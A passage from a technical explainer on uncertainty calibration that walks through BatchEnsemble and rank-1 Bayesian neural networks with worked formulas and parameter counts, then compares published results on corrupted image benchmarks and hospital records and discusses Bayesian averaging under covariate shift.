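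A few labels from the target make such assumptions unnecessary. A temperature fitted only on 16 labelled answers from the new task lowered the grading models' Brier score by 0.171 and did harm in 9% of transfers, compared with 0.147 and 13% for a temperature from another task. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A temperature fitted this way also suits only the shift the labels came from. In the two-class example, labels from blurred photographs would give $T = 7.4$, which would make the classifier underconfident by 25 points on sharp photographs.

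## How do rank-1 ensembles and rank-1 Bayesian networks work?

A deep ensemble can lower its confidence under shift without labels from the new data, but it has to store a full network for every member. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) introduced an ensemble that needs little more memory than one network. Its members share every weight matrix, and each member rescales the shared matrices with its own small vectors. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) replaced these vectors with probability distributions, which turns the ensemble into a Bayesian neural network.

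### Several members from one weight matrix

A linear layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs multiplies its input $x$ by an $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$. In BatchEnsemble, member $k$ also has a vector $r_k$ with one number for each output and a vector $s_k$ with one number for each input. Its weights are

$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The outer product $r_k s_k^\top$ has the same shape as $W$, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $r_k$ times the $j$-th number of $s_k$. It has rank 1 because all its rows are multiples of one vector, $s_k$. Each number in $r_k$ therefore rescales all the weights leading into one output, and each number in $s_k$ rescales all the weights leading out of one input. Papers differ on the letters. Wen and colleagues use $r$ for the inputs and $s$ for the outputs, while the convention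 above comes from Dusenberry and colleagues.

A program never has to build the member matrices. Leaving out the index $k$, output $i$ of a member is

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\, r_i s_j\, x_j = r_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, (s_j x_j),$$

because $r_i$ is the same in every term of the sum. For the whole layer this gives

$$(W \circ r s^\top)\, x = r \circ \bigl(W (s \circ x)\bigr).$$

Rescaling the weights is thus the same as rescaling the inputs, multiplying by the shared matrix, and rescaling the outputs. Take

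$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Building the member's matrix first gives

$$W \circ r s^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W \circ r s^\top)\, x = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ -10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The other route starts with $s \circ x = (2, 1)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(4, 10)$, and multiplying by $r$ gives $(4, -10)$ again.

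The second route lets one pass run all the members. Networks process inputs in batches, with each input as one row of a matrix $X$. If the matching rows of $S$ and $R$ hold the vectors of the member assigned to each input, the layer computes

$$Y = \phi\bigl(((X \circ S)\, W^\top) \circ R\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the layer's activation function. Suppose that a second member has only ones in its two vectors. With the input $(2, 2)$ in both rows of $X$, the rows of $X \circ S$ are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. A single multiplication by $W^\top$ turns them into $(4, 10)$ and $(6, 14)$, and $R$ flips one sign to give $(4, -10)$ and $(6, 14)$. The same trick works for recurrent layers and for convolutions, where the vectors rescale whole channels.

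### What the sharing saves

A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights. Each member adds two vectors of 1,024 numbers, so four members bring the total to 1,056,768. Four separate layers would need 4,194,304. With $K$ members, the relative increase is

$$\frac{K(m+n)}{mn} = K\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

which is 0.8% here but 12.5% for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The saving is therefore greatest in wide networks. For a ResNet-32, a fairly small image classifier, Wen and colleagues give an increase of 10% for four members. Many implementations also give each member its own biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) treats them as optional, at a cost of one more number per output and member.

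When each input goes through a single member, the extra computation is almost nil, as Wen and colleagues say, because entrywise products take little computation compared with matrix multiplication. But to predict with four members, the layer has to multiply four differently scaled copies of each input by $W$, which takes about four times the arithmetic of a single network. How much longer this takes depends on how many rows the hardware can process in parallel. Wen and colleagues report that prediction with four members was three times faster than with four separate networks.

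### Splitting or repeating the batch

One of the two ways to divide the training data among the members is to split each batch, as Wen and colleagues did. With 128 images and four members, each member receives 32. The shared matrix is trained on all 128 images, but each member's own vectors are trained on only a quarter of them. To make up for this, they trained BatchEnsemble for 375 epochs, or passes through the training set, instead of the single network's 250. They say a batch four times as large would have worked equally well. They also needed at least 32 images per member for batch normalisation, a common layer that standardises each channel by its mean and variance over the batch.

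The alternative is to repeat the batch, so that 128 images become 512 rows. Each member then sees all the data at every step, but training takes longer, according to Zamyatin and colleagues. Wen and colleagues say that splitting may also make the members more diverse, because they train on different images at each step. *Source code for torch_uncertainty.methods.batch_ensemble*, from the TorchUncertainty software library for uncertainty estimation, splits the batch by default in training, with repetition as an option. At test time it always repeats the inputs, because averaging the predictions requires every member to predict on the same image.

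### Starting values and normalisation

The members must start with different vectors. If they started with the same vectors and trained on the same batches, they would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another, apart from any random noise in training. Wen and colleagues therefore set each number in $r_k$ and $s_k$ to 1 or −1 at random. They considered adding a loss term that rewards disagreement, but found that random signs gave enough diversity without it.

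*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares random signs with two alternatives, normal distributions with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 or 0.5. The choice determines how similar the members are before training. For normally distributed factors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity between two members' weight matrices in a large layer is about

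$$\frac{1}{(1 + \sigma^2)^2},$$

which is 0.98 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.64 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With random signs it is close to zero, as it would be for two independent networks, although corresponding weights still have the same size in every member. The layer in TorchUncertainty's *BatchLinear* uses the middle option, with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5.

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* also gives each member its own batch normalisation, as is often recommended for BatchEnsemble. If batch normalisation comes directly after a layer and uses a separate mean and variance for each member, it cancels the size of every output factor and leaves only its sign. Doubling a channel also doubles its standard deviation, so the standardised channel stays the same. Batch normalisation does not cancel the input factors in this way, because they change how the inputs combine.

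*LoMETab* (2026), a variant for tabular data, lets members differ more. It multiplies $W$ entry by entry with $1 + A_k B_k^\top$, where $A_k$ and $B_k$ are narrow matrices belonging to member $k$ and the 1 is a matrix of ones. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ each have at least two columns, this can produce every matrix that BatchEnsemble can, because an outer product minus a matrix of ones has rank at most 2. The initial size of the entries in $A_k$ and $B_k$ controls how far apart the members start.

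### From vectors to distributions

Ordinary Bayesian neural networks have twice as many parameters as standard networks and tend to underfit, meaning that they don't fit even their training data well. Dusenberry and colleagues wanted to remedy both weaknesses. One likely cause of underfitting is the noise from sampling millions of weights at each training step. A rank-1 BNN keeps a single value for each entry of $W$ and puts distributions only on $r$ and $s$, which reduces the number of random quantities to tens of thousands.

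In the Gaussian version, every factor has its own learned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A sample is

$$r_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

so training can adjust both numbers by gradient descent. In the two-by-two example, let the means of $r$ be $(1, -1)$ with standard deviation 0.1, and keep $s$ fixed. The outputs then have means of 4 and −10 and standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.0. The noise in an output is proportional to its size, because the random factor multiplies it.

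The batched formula still applies, with sampled vectors in the rows of $R$ and $S$, so each image can have its own sample without extra matrix multiplications. A Bayesian network with a distribution on every weight would have to build a new weight matrix for each image or use a special technique to avoid this. Independent samples for each image make the gradients less noisy than one sample shared by the whole batch.

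### The loss, term by term

Let $q(r)$ and $q(s)$ be the learned distributions and $p(r)$ and $p(s)$ the priors. For a batch of $B$ images from a training set of $N$, Dusenberry and colleagues minimise

$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L} = {} & -\frac{N}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{E}_{q(r)q(s)}\bigl[\log p(y_b \mid x_b, W, r, s)\bigr] \\ & + \text{KL}\bigl(q(r) \,\|\, p(r)\bigr) + \text{KL}\bigl(q(s) \,\|\, p(s)\bigr) - \log p(W). \end{aligned}$$

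The first term is the usual NLL, averaged over random draws of the factors. In practice, one draw per image is enough to estimate it. Multiplying by $N/B$ scales the batch's NLL up to the whole training set. With 50,000 images and a batch of 128, each image's NLL is multiplied by about 390.

The next two terms are Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far the learned distributions have moved from the priors. For a single factor with a Gaussian prior of mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the divergence is

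$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

On CIFAR-10, Dusenberry and colleagues used a prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. A factor that matches the prior exactly has a penalty of zero. Moving its mean to 1.2 raises the penalty to 2, and moving it to −1 raises the penalty to 200. The prior pulls all the factors towards 1, where they leave $W$ unchanged, so a large deviation must improve the fit to the data enough to outweigh its penalty. The logarithm in the formula keeps $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero, since it grows without limit as $\sigma$ gets smaller.

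The last term is the prior on the shared weights, a normal distribution with mean zero. Up to a constant, this term equals the sum of the squared weights times a fixed number, which is the L2 penalty that most networks already use. In a network with many layers, the KL terms and the penalty are summed over all layers.

### Gaussian and Cauchy priors

A prior on the factors also implies a prior on the weights they rescale. If a shared weight $w_{ij}$ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, then for given factors the member's weight $w_{ij} r_i s_j$ is normal with standard deviation $\tau\,|r_i s_j|$. Averaging over the factors gives a mixture of normal distributions with different widths. Statisticians call this prior hierarchical because it has one level for the weights and another for their scales. Weights into the same output share $r_i$, and weights out of the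 same input share $s_j$, so a small factor shrinks a whole row or column of weights.

An inverse-gamma prior on the squared scale $r_i^2$ makes the weights follow a Student-t distribution, and a half-Cauchy prior on $r_i$ gives the horseshoe, which is commonly used to set most weights near zero. Both priors keep the scales positive. Dusenberry and colleagues also allow negative scales, so a layer can reverse the sign of an input or output. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this gave better NLL and ECE than positive scales with about the same accuracy, while on corrupted images the NLL was equal.

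Dusenberry and colleagues' two main options are the Gaussian and the Cauchy distribution, which has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a Gaussian factor falls between 0.8 and 1.2 about 95% of the time. A Cauchy factor with the same centre and a scale of 0.1 falls outside that range about 30% of the time, and about 6% of the time it is below 0 or above 2. They argue that these larger perturbations spread the activations out during training, so that unfamiliar inputs cause less of a mismatch later. The heavy tails can also destabilise training, which they say explains the Cauchy version's weaker results on deeper and recurrent networks. They used much smaller scales for those networks, 0.005 on ImageNet and 0.0001 for a recurrent network trained on hospital records.

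The hierarchical account describes the prior better than it describes the trained network, because training chooses a single value for each shared weight and leaves only the factors random. With a Gaussian prior as narrow as 0.1, the weights implied by the prior are also close to normal. More unusual shapes appear only with wider priors or heavier tails.

### A mixture of components

A single Gaussian on the factors describes variation around one solution. To cover several solutions, as a deep ensemble does, Dusenberry and colleagues use a mixture of $K$ components:

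$$q(r, s) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k(r)\, q_k(s).$$

Each component has its own means and standard deviations in every layer and acts as an ensemble member. If all the standard deviations are zero, each component always produces the same two vectors per layer, and the mixture makes the same predictions as BatchEnsemble. Dusenberry and colleagues therefore interpret BatchEnsemble as a mixture of point masses. The training losses are not equivalent, because the KL divergence becomes infinite at zero variance. BatchEnsemble trains without the KL terms.

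Storing a mean and a standard deviation for each factor takes twice as many extra parameters as BatchEnsemble. For the layer with 1,024 inputs and outputs, leaving out biases, the totals are:

| Layer | Parameters | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| single network | 1,048,576 | |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 1,056,768 | 0.8% |
| rank-1 BNN, 4 components | 1,064,960 | 1.6% |
| BNN with a Gaussian on every weight | 2,097,152 | 100% |
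| deep ensemble, 4 members | 4,194,304 | 300% |

The published figures for a whole network are less consistent. Dusenberry and colleagues state in their abstract that a mixture of ten components adds only 0.4% to the parameters of a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. In their ImageNet results, they report 25.6 million parameters for the plain network, 25.8 million for BatchEnsemble and 26.0 million for the rank-1 BNN, which is an increase of 1.6% with only four components. If the increase is proportional to $K$, ten components would add about 4%, and one would add roughly 0.4%. They also report 146.7 million parameters for the deep ensemble of ResNet-50s, although four such networks would have 102.4 million. The rank-1 BNN is far smaller than a deep ensemble on any of these figures, but 1.6% for four components is the safer number to quote.

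*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also gives a figure of about $2(m+n)$ extra parameters per layer for each component, but it writes the weights as $(1 + r s^\top) \circ W$. This defines a different family of matrices from the original formula, and the shared weights stay unchanged when the factors are 0 instead of 1.

Sharing one weight matrix keeps the number of parameters low, but it also limits how much the components can differ, since each can only rescale the matrix's rows and columns. Dusenberry and colleagues prove that this rescaling can reproduce many kinds of small variation around a trained network, but Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical after training.

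### Which factors, and how many components?

Dusenberry and colleagues tested their design choices on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version with a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels. They first tried distributions on the input factors only, on the output factors only, and on both. Factors without a distribution had a single learned value. On clean images, accuracy was about the same for all three, with small differences in NLL and ECE. On corrupted images, distributions on both gave the best accuracy, NLL and ECE. Dusenberry and colleagues suggest that adjusting the uncertainty at both ends of a layer helps under shift. Each setting had only three runs, so the small differences on clean images may be due to chance.

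They then varied $K$ from 1 to 16, with five runs each, and tuned the training length separately for each value. Every measure improved from one component to eight, on both clean and corrupted images, and got worse at sixteen. The decline may have come from training, because they repeated the batch for every component but kept the total number of rows constant to fit into memory. If memory has room for 512 rows, four components can train on 128 different images at each step, while sixteen can train on only 32. Since the number of components and the number of images per step changed together, the experiment doesn't show that sixteen components are too many in principle. All their main experiments use four components, although eight did better in this test.

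### Average or log-mixture likelihood?

With several components, the fit to the data can be measured in two ways. Let $p_k$ be the probability that component $k$ gives to the true class. The loss above averages the components' log-likelihoods. One could instead average their probabilities first and then take the logarithm, which gives the log-mixture likelihood. By Jensen's inequality, which is also why an ensemble's NLL is never worse than its members' mean NLL,

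$$\log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k.$$

If two components assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log-mixture NLL is 0.69 and the average NLL is 1.20. The log-mixture NLL evaluates the prediction the network will make and gives a tighter bound on the likelihood of the data under the model, so in theory it should be the better objective.

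The two also teach the components differently. Writing $\theta_k$ for the parameters of component $k$, the gradients are

$$\begin{aligned} \nabla_{\theta_k} \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} p_j &= \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k, \\ \nabla_{\theta_k} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j} \log p_j &= \frac{1}{K}\, \nabla_{\theta_k} \log p_k. \end{aligned}$$

(The original paper misprints the second gradient.) Under the log-mixture, a component's gradient depends on how well the others do on the same image. In the two-component example, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 0.09 for each component. Under the average, it is 0.05 for the good component and 0.45 for the poor one. The average therefore trains each component to classify every image correctly, while the log-mixture gives a component only a small gradient to correct a mistake if another component already has the right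 answer.

Dusenberry and colleagues found that both objectives gave similar results on the training data. The average did better on test images, both for the individual components and for the mixture, even though the log-mixture gives the tighter bound. They conjecture that the average is easier to optimise and lets the components explore more distinct solutions. It is also the loss that a deep ensemble uses implicitly, because its members train independently.

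### Small initial variance and KL annealing

The standard deviations of the factors also need starting values. Dusenberry and colleagues set them by analogy with dropout. Dropout at rate $p$ multiplies each unit by 0 with probability $p$ and by $1/(1-p)$ otherwise. This random factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Typical dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.3 correspond to standard deviations of 0.33 to 0.65. In a sweep with 96 runs for each setting, starting with this much noise gave clearly lower accuracy, slightly better calibration and about the same NLL. Dusenberry and colleagues preferred higher accuracy, so they start the Gaussian version at $p = 0.001$ ($\sigma$ of about 0.03) and the Cauchy version on images at $p = 10^{-6}$ (a scale of 0.001).

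Starting with low variance makes the network behave almost like an ordinary one early in training. KL annealing has a similar purpose. It multiplies the KL terms by a weight that rises from 0 to 1, so the network can fit the data before the prior has its full effect. Dusenberry and colleagues describe a linear rise over two-thirds of training and report that using a third or a quarter of training instead made little difference. Their ImageNet settings match the two-thirds figure, at 90 of 135 epochs, but on CIFAR the rise took 200 of 250. After annealing, the KL terms keep their full weight. Many other Bayesian networks use a permanently lower weight to improve accuracy, which makes the result harder to interpret as an approximate posterior.

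If the distributions over a rank-1 BNN's factors start out very narrow, they may never widen enough, because the likelihood term penalises added noise. The network could then end up close to a BatchEnsemble with a slightly different penalty on its factors.

### More samples at test time

After training, a rank-1 BNN can draw several samples from each component and average over all of them. BatchEnsemble cannot, because its members have no variance. Dusenberry and colleagues trained a Gaussian network with one sample per component and then evaluated it with 1, 4 and 25:

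| Samples per component | Predictions averaged | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0.128 | 0.84 | 76.7% | 0.080 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.126 | 0.80 | 77.3% | 0.074 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.125 | 0.77 | 77.8% | 0.070 |

Extra samples make little difference on clean CIFAR-10 images but help on corrupted ones, so the learned distributions contain some useful uncertainty beyond the differences between components. However, drawing 25 samples from each of four components takes 100 times as much arithmetic per prediction as a single network. In the main image experiments, the Cauchy version uses four samples per component and the Gaussian version uses one, which gives the Cauchy version a modest advantage in direct comparisons.

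The network has to average its components' probabilities, not their logits. Suppose there are two classes, and one component favours the first by a logit gap of 4 while the other favours the second by a gap of 1. Their probabilities for the first class are 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the logits first would give a gap of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, which hides much of the disagreement.

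### Training and prediction step by step

To train a rank-1 BNN with $K$ components:

1. Add rank-1 factors to every layer except the normalisation layers. Initialise $W$ as in an ordinary network. For each component, draw the means of $r$ and $s$ either as random signs or from a normal distribution centred at 1, and set their standard deviations close to zero. The biases don't need distributions, which made no difference in the experiments of Dusenberry and colleagues.
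2. Take a batch of $B$ images and repeat it $K$ times, so that each component receives every image.
3. In each layer, draw a sample of $r$ and $s$ for each of the $BK$ rows from the distributions of that row's component.
4. Multiply the layer's inputs by $s$, the result by the shared matrix, and the outputs by $r$. Then add the biases and apply the activation function.
5. Compute the NLL of every row, average it over the components, and scale the sum over images by $N/B$. Add the KL terms, multiplied by the current annealing weight, and the L2 penalty on $W$.
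6. Update the shared weights, the means and the standard deviations by gradient descent. Increase the annealing weight until it reaches 1, and return to step 2.

BatchEnsemble uses the same procedure without sampling or the KL terms. Its vectors are ordinary parameters, and in step 2 it can split the batch among the members instead of repeating it.

To predict the class of a new image:

1. Repeat the image once for each component, or $M$ times for each component to use $M$ samples.
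2. Draw the factors for every row and run all the rows through the network in one pass. BatchEnsemble uses each member's fixed vectors.
3. Apply the softmax to each row separately, then average the resulting probabilities.
4. Read the predicted class and its confidence from the averaged probabilities.

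## How well calibrated are rank-1 networks on corrupted data?

Wen and colleagues, who invented BatchEnsemble, first tested it on corrupted images in 2020, comparing it with dropout and a full ensemble on CIFAR-10. Dusenberry and colleagues, who invented rank-1 BNNs, first tested them the same year against more methods on three image datasets.

### BatchEnsemble's first results

Wen and colleagues trained a widened ResNet-32 in four forms: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a BatchEnsemble with four members, and a full ensemble of four networks. On clean CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for the single network and 0.023 for the full ensemble. On CIFAR-100 its improvement was smaller, with an ECE of 0.089 compared with 0.093 for the single network and 0.068 for the full ensemble. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 80.3%, compared with 78.3% for the single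 network and 81.0% for the full ensemble. On that dataset, BatchEnsemble, with its shared weights, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy but only about a sixth of its gain in calibration.

For CIFAR-10-C, Wen and colleagues published box plots instead of numbers. They report that BatchEnsemble was about as accurate as dropout at every severity, and that its average ECE was better than dropout's as severity increased. They averaged eight passes for dropout because using 128 made no significant difference. They say this takes eight times as much computation as BatchEnsemble at test time, but BatchEnsemble also has to run four members, so the ratio is closer to two.

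Adding dropout to BatchEnsemble improved accuracy and calibration and made it competitive with the full ensemble. Dropout adds random noise around each member, as a rank-1 BNN does, so this was an early hint that four fixed members might not be enough.

### ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Dusenberry and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a Wide ResNet-28-10 on both CIFAR datasets, with ten random seeds for each method. The table gives their results on the corrupted test sets, averaged over corruption types and severities. "Full variational BNN" means a network with a Gaussian distribution over every weight. The small deep ensemble has four networks of half the usual width, so it has about as many parameters as one standard network.

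| Data | Method | ECE | NLL | Accuracy | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-C | single network | 0.105 | 3.20 | 40.5% | 25.6M |
| | BatchEnsemble | 0.120 | 3.23 | 41.4% | 25.8M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Gaussian | 0.054 | 2.95 | 42.9% | 26.0M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Cauchy | 0.059 | 2.98 | 42.5% | 26.0M |
| | deep ensemble | 0.050 | 2.98 | 42.1% | 146.7M |
| CIFAR-10-C | single network | 0.153 | 1.05 | 76.1% | 36.5M |
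| | BatchEnsemble | 0.129 | 1.02 | 77.5% | 36.6M |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.166 | 1.27 | 68.8% | 36.5M |
| | full variational BNN | 0.181 | 1.46 | 71.3% | 73M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Gaussian | 0.080 | 0.84 | 76.7% | 36.6M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Cauchy | 0.090 | 0.74 | 80.5% | 36.6M |
| | small deep ensemble | 0.089 | 0.84 | 77.2% | 36.7M |
| | deep ensemble | 0.087 | 0.81 | 77.9% | 146M |
| CIFAR-100-C | single network | 0.239 | 2.70 | 51.3% | 36.5M |
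| | BatchEnsemble | 0.191 | 2.49 | 54.1% | 36.6M |
| | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.148 | 2.33 | 51.5% | 36.5M |
| | full variational BNN | 0.299 | 3.48 | 48.0% | 73M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Gaussian | 0.117 | 2.24 | 53.8% | 36.6M |
| | rank-1 BNN, Cauchy | 0.142 | 2.04 | 57.8% | 36.6M |
| | small deep ensemble | 0.111 | 2.19 | 53.7% | 36.7M |
| | deep ensemble | 0.138 | 2.27 | 54.1% | 146M |

The Gaussian rank-1 BNN had about half the single network's ECE on all three datasets. BatchEnsemble lowered the ECE on both CIFAR datasets but raised it on ImageNet-C, from 0.105 to 0.120, even though accuracy improved by almost a point. It also raised the ECE on clean ImageNet images, from 0.039 to 0.053. One possible reason is that its members rarely disagree, as Zamyatin and colleagues later found on CIFAR-10.

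Rank-1 BNNs and deep ensembles perform more similarly than the paper's summary suggests. Dusenberry and colleagues write that on CIFAR-100, at equal size, rank-1 BNNs beat deep ensembles by a significant margin on every metric. But on CIFAR-100-C, the small deep ensemble has the lowest ECE of any method and a better NLL than the Gaussian rank-1 network. The Cauchy version has better NLL and accuracy than the ensemble. On ImageNet-C, the large ensemble has slightly lower ECE and slightly lower accuracy than either rank-1 network. The tables give means without the spread between seeds, so it's hard to tell whether a difference like 0.054 against 0.050 is meaningful.

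More parameters did not guarantee better calibration either. On CIFAR-100-C, the small ensemble had a lower ECE than the ensemble four times its size, at nearly the same accuracy, possibly because narrower networks are less overconfident to begin with. Dropout was worse calibrated than the single network on CIFAR-10-C but much better calibrated on CIFAR-100-C. Ovadia and colleagues, however, had found it far better calibrated than a plain network on corrupted CIFAR-10, so its ranking evidently depends on the network and probably on the dropout rate.

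The CIFAR-10-C results may also slightly overstate the rank-1 BNN's performance, because Dusenberry and colleagues compared their design options on CIFAR-10-C and then used the same benchmark for the final comparison. Results on the other two corrupted datasets are less subject to this bias.

### Lower confidence or higher accuracy?

A network can reduce its overconfidence by being less confident or by being right more often. The published figures allow a rough check of which happened. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by exactly the ECE. Under heavy corruption this is close to the usual pattern, so adding the ECE to the accuracy gives an approximate mean confidence:

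| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C confidence (approx.) | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C confidence (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network | 76.1% | 91.4% | 51.3% | 75.2% |
| BatchEnsemble | 77.5% | 90.4% | 54.1% | 73.2% |
| rank-1 BNN, Gaussian | 76.7% | 84.7% | 53.8% | 65.5% |
| rank-1 BNN, Cauchy | 80.5% | 89.5% | 57.8% | 72.0% |
| deep ensemble | 77.9% | 86.6% | 54.1% | 67.9% |

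On this estimate, the Gaussian and Cauchy versions improve on BatchEnsemble in different ways. The Gaussian version is slightly less accurate than BatchEnsemble on both datasets but 6 to 8 points less confident. The Cauchy version is almost as confident as BatchEnsemble and 3 to 4 points more accurate. This explains why the Cauchy version has the best NLL and accuracy on the corrupted CIFAR images but not the best ECE. On ImageNet-C, the Gaussian version is slightly better than the Cauchy version on all three measures.

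The Cauchy version's extra test-time samples don't explain its higher accuracy, since even with 25 samples per component, the Gaussian version stays well below the Cauchy version's 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C. The extra samples help the Gaussian version mostly on corrupted data, where they also lower its NLL to 0.77, below the large deep ensemble's 0.81.

### The missing temperature-scaled baseline

None of these tables includes a temperature-scaled network. Wen and colleagues cite Ovadia and colleagues' finding that ensembles beat temperature scaling on corrupted CIFAR-10, but they did not compare BatchEnsemble with temperature scaling, nor did Dusenberry and colleagues compare rank-1 BNNs with it.

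The omission matters most for the Gaussian version. If its ECE on the CIFAR datasets is lower mainly because it is less confident at about the same accuracy, then dividing a single network's logits by a suitable number might achieve much of the same effect with almost no extra computation. A temperature fitted on clean images may well be too small, as it was in the two-class example, but these experiments don't measure the size of the shortfall. Temperature scaling could not match the Cauchy version's gain in accuracy.

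Temperature scaling, the missing baseline, lowered a plain network's median ECE by 61% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 29% on corrupted ImageNet in the 2019 benchmark. The Gaussian rank-1 BNN lowered mean ECE by 48% and 49%, respectively. These percentages don't show which method is better, because the networks differ and a median gives less weight to the most severe corruptions than a mean does. But they suggest that the rank-1 BNN's advantage over temperature scaling could be large on ImageNet and small or absent on CIFAR-10.

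### Hospital records

Dusenberry and colleagues also tested a recurrent network on predicting whether patients would die, using MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised hospital records. They averaged results over 25 seeds, with 25 samples per seed for the Bayesian models. Besides NLL and ECE, they report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which is higher when a model better ranks the patients who died above those who survived.

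| Method | ECE | NLL | AUC-PR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network | 0.0135 | 0.213 | 0.390 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.0162 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| BNN, distributions on the input embeddings | 0.0160 | 0.212 | 0.391 |
| BNN, distributions on all weights | 0.0161 | 0.221 | 0.373 |
| rank-1 BNN, Gaussian | 0.0132 | 0.209 | 0.391 |
| rank-1 BNN, Cauchy | 0.0130 | 0.211 | 0.383 |
| deep ensemble | 0.0103 | 0.206 | 0.396 |

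The paper claims that the rank-1 network "outperforms all other baselines" on every metric, but the deep ensemble has the best score in all three columns. The Gaussian version only ties with two other methods on AUC-PR, and its ECE is nearly the same as the single network's. BatchEnsemble again made calibration worse. The test patients came from the same database as the training patients, with no shifted test set, so the experiment doesn't measure calibration under shift. It does show that the rank-1 BNN works on non-image data, with a modest gain in NLL.

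### Would a more accurate posterior do better?

A rank-1 BNN approximates an average over the posterior, which should make its predictions less confident on unfamiliar inputs. This may explain its results on corrupted images. If so, a closer approximation should work even better. The full variational BNN had the worst ECE on both corrupted CIFAR datasets, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation because that network also fitted the clean data poorly.

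Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) ran a much stronger test in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that does not change how inputs relate to labels, such as noise added to a photograph of a dog. They sampled networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows simulated trajectories through the space of weights and uses the whole training set at every step. HMC approximates the posterior far more accurately than variational inference, but it requires so much computation that even their small networks took hours on eight processors. They compared the averaged predictions of 90 sampled networks with those of a single network trained conventionally with an L2 penalty and those of a deep ensemble of ten networks.

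The Bayesian average was more accurate than the deep ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images, but less accurate than even the single network on most corruptions. On MNIST digits with fog or changed brightness, one convolutional version fell to random guessing while the deep ensemble stayed above 90%. An earlier experiment with a larger network, a ResNet-20, showed the same reversal, with the Bayesian average 5 points better on clean CIFAR-10 images and 25 points worse on heavily pixelated ones (44% against 69%).

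Corruption hurt calibration less than accuracy. Averaged over corruptions, the Bayesian networks still had better ECE and log-likelihood than the single network, but at high severity they were much worse than the deep ensemble. Under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, they did worse than the single network on both measures.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that poor accuracy on corrupted images is a failure even if a Bayesian network is only meant to represent uncertainty accurately. They note that many of these images are still easy to recognise, so a good account of uncertainty shouldn't produce almost uninformative predictions for a slightly noisy picture. This seems right, especially since methods that need less compute are both more accurate and better calibrated on the same images.

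### How posterior averaging goes wrong

The simplest case is a pixel that is black, with value zero, in every training image, as many pixels near the edge of MNIST digits are. In a fully connected network, the first layer multiplies this pixel by a weight $w$. The product is always zero in training, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $w$, and if the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

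$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(w).$$

The posterior for this weight is the same as the prior, so the weight is random in every sampled network. Ordinary training with an L2 penalty instead pushes it to zero.

The difference has no effect until the pixel changes. Suppose that 100 such pixels take the value 1 in a corrupted image and that the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in some of the experiments. The sum of their contributions to a hidden unit then has a standard deviation of

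$$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1.$$

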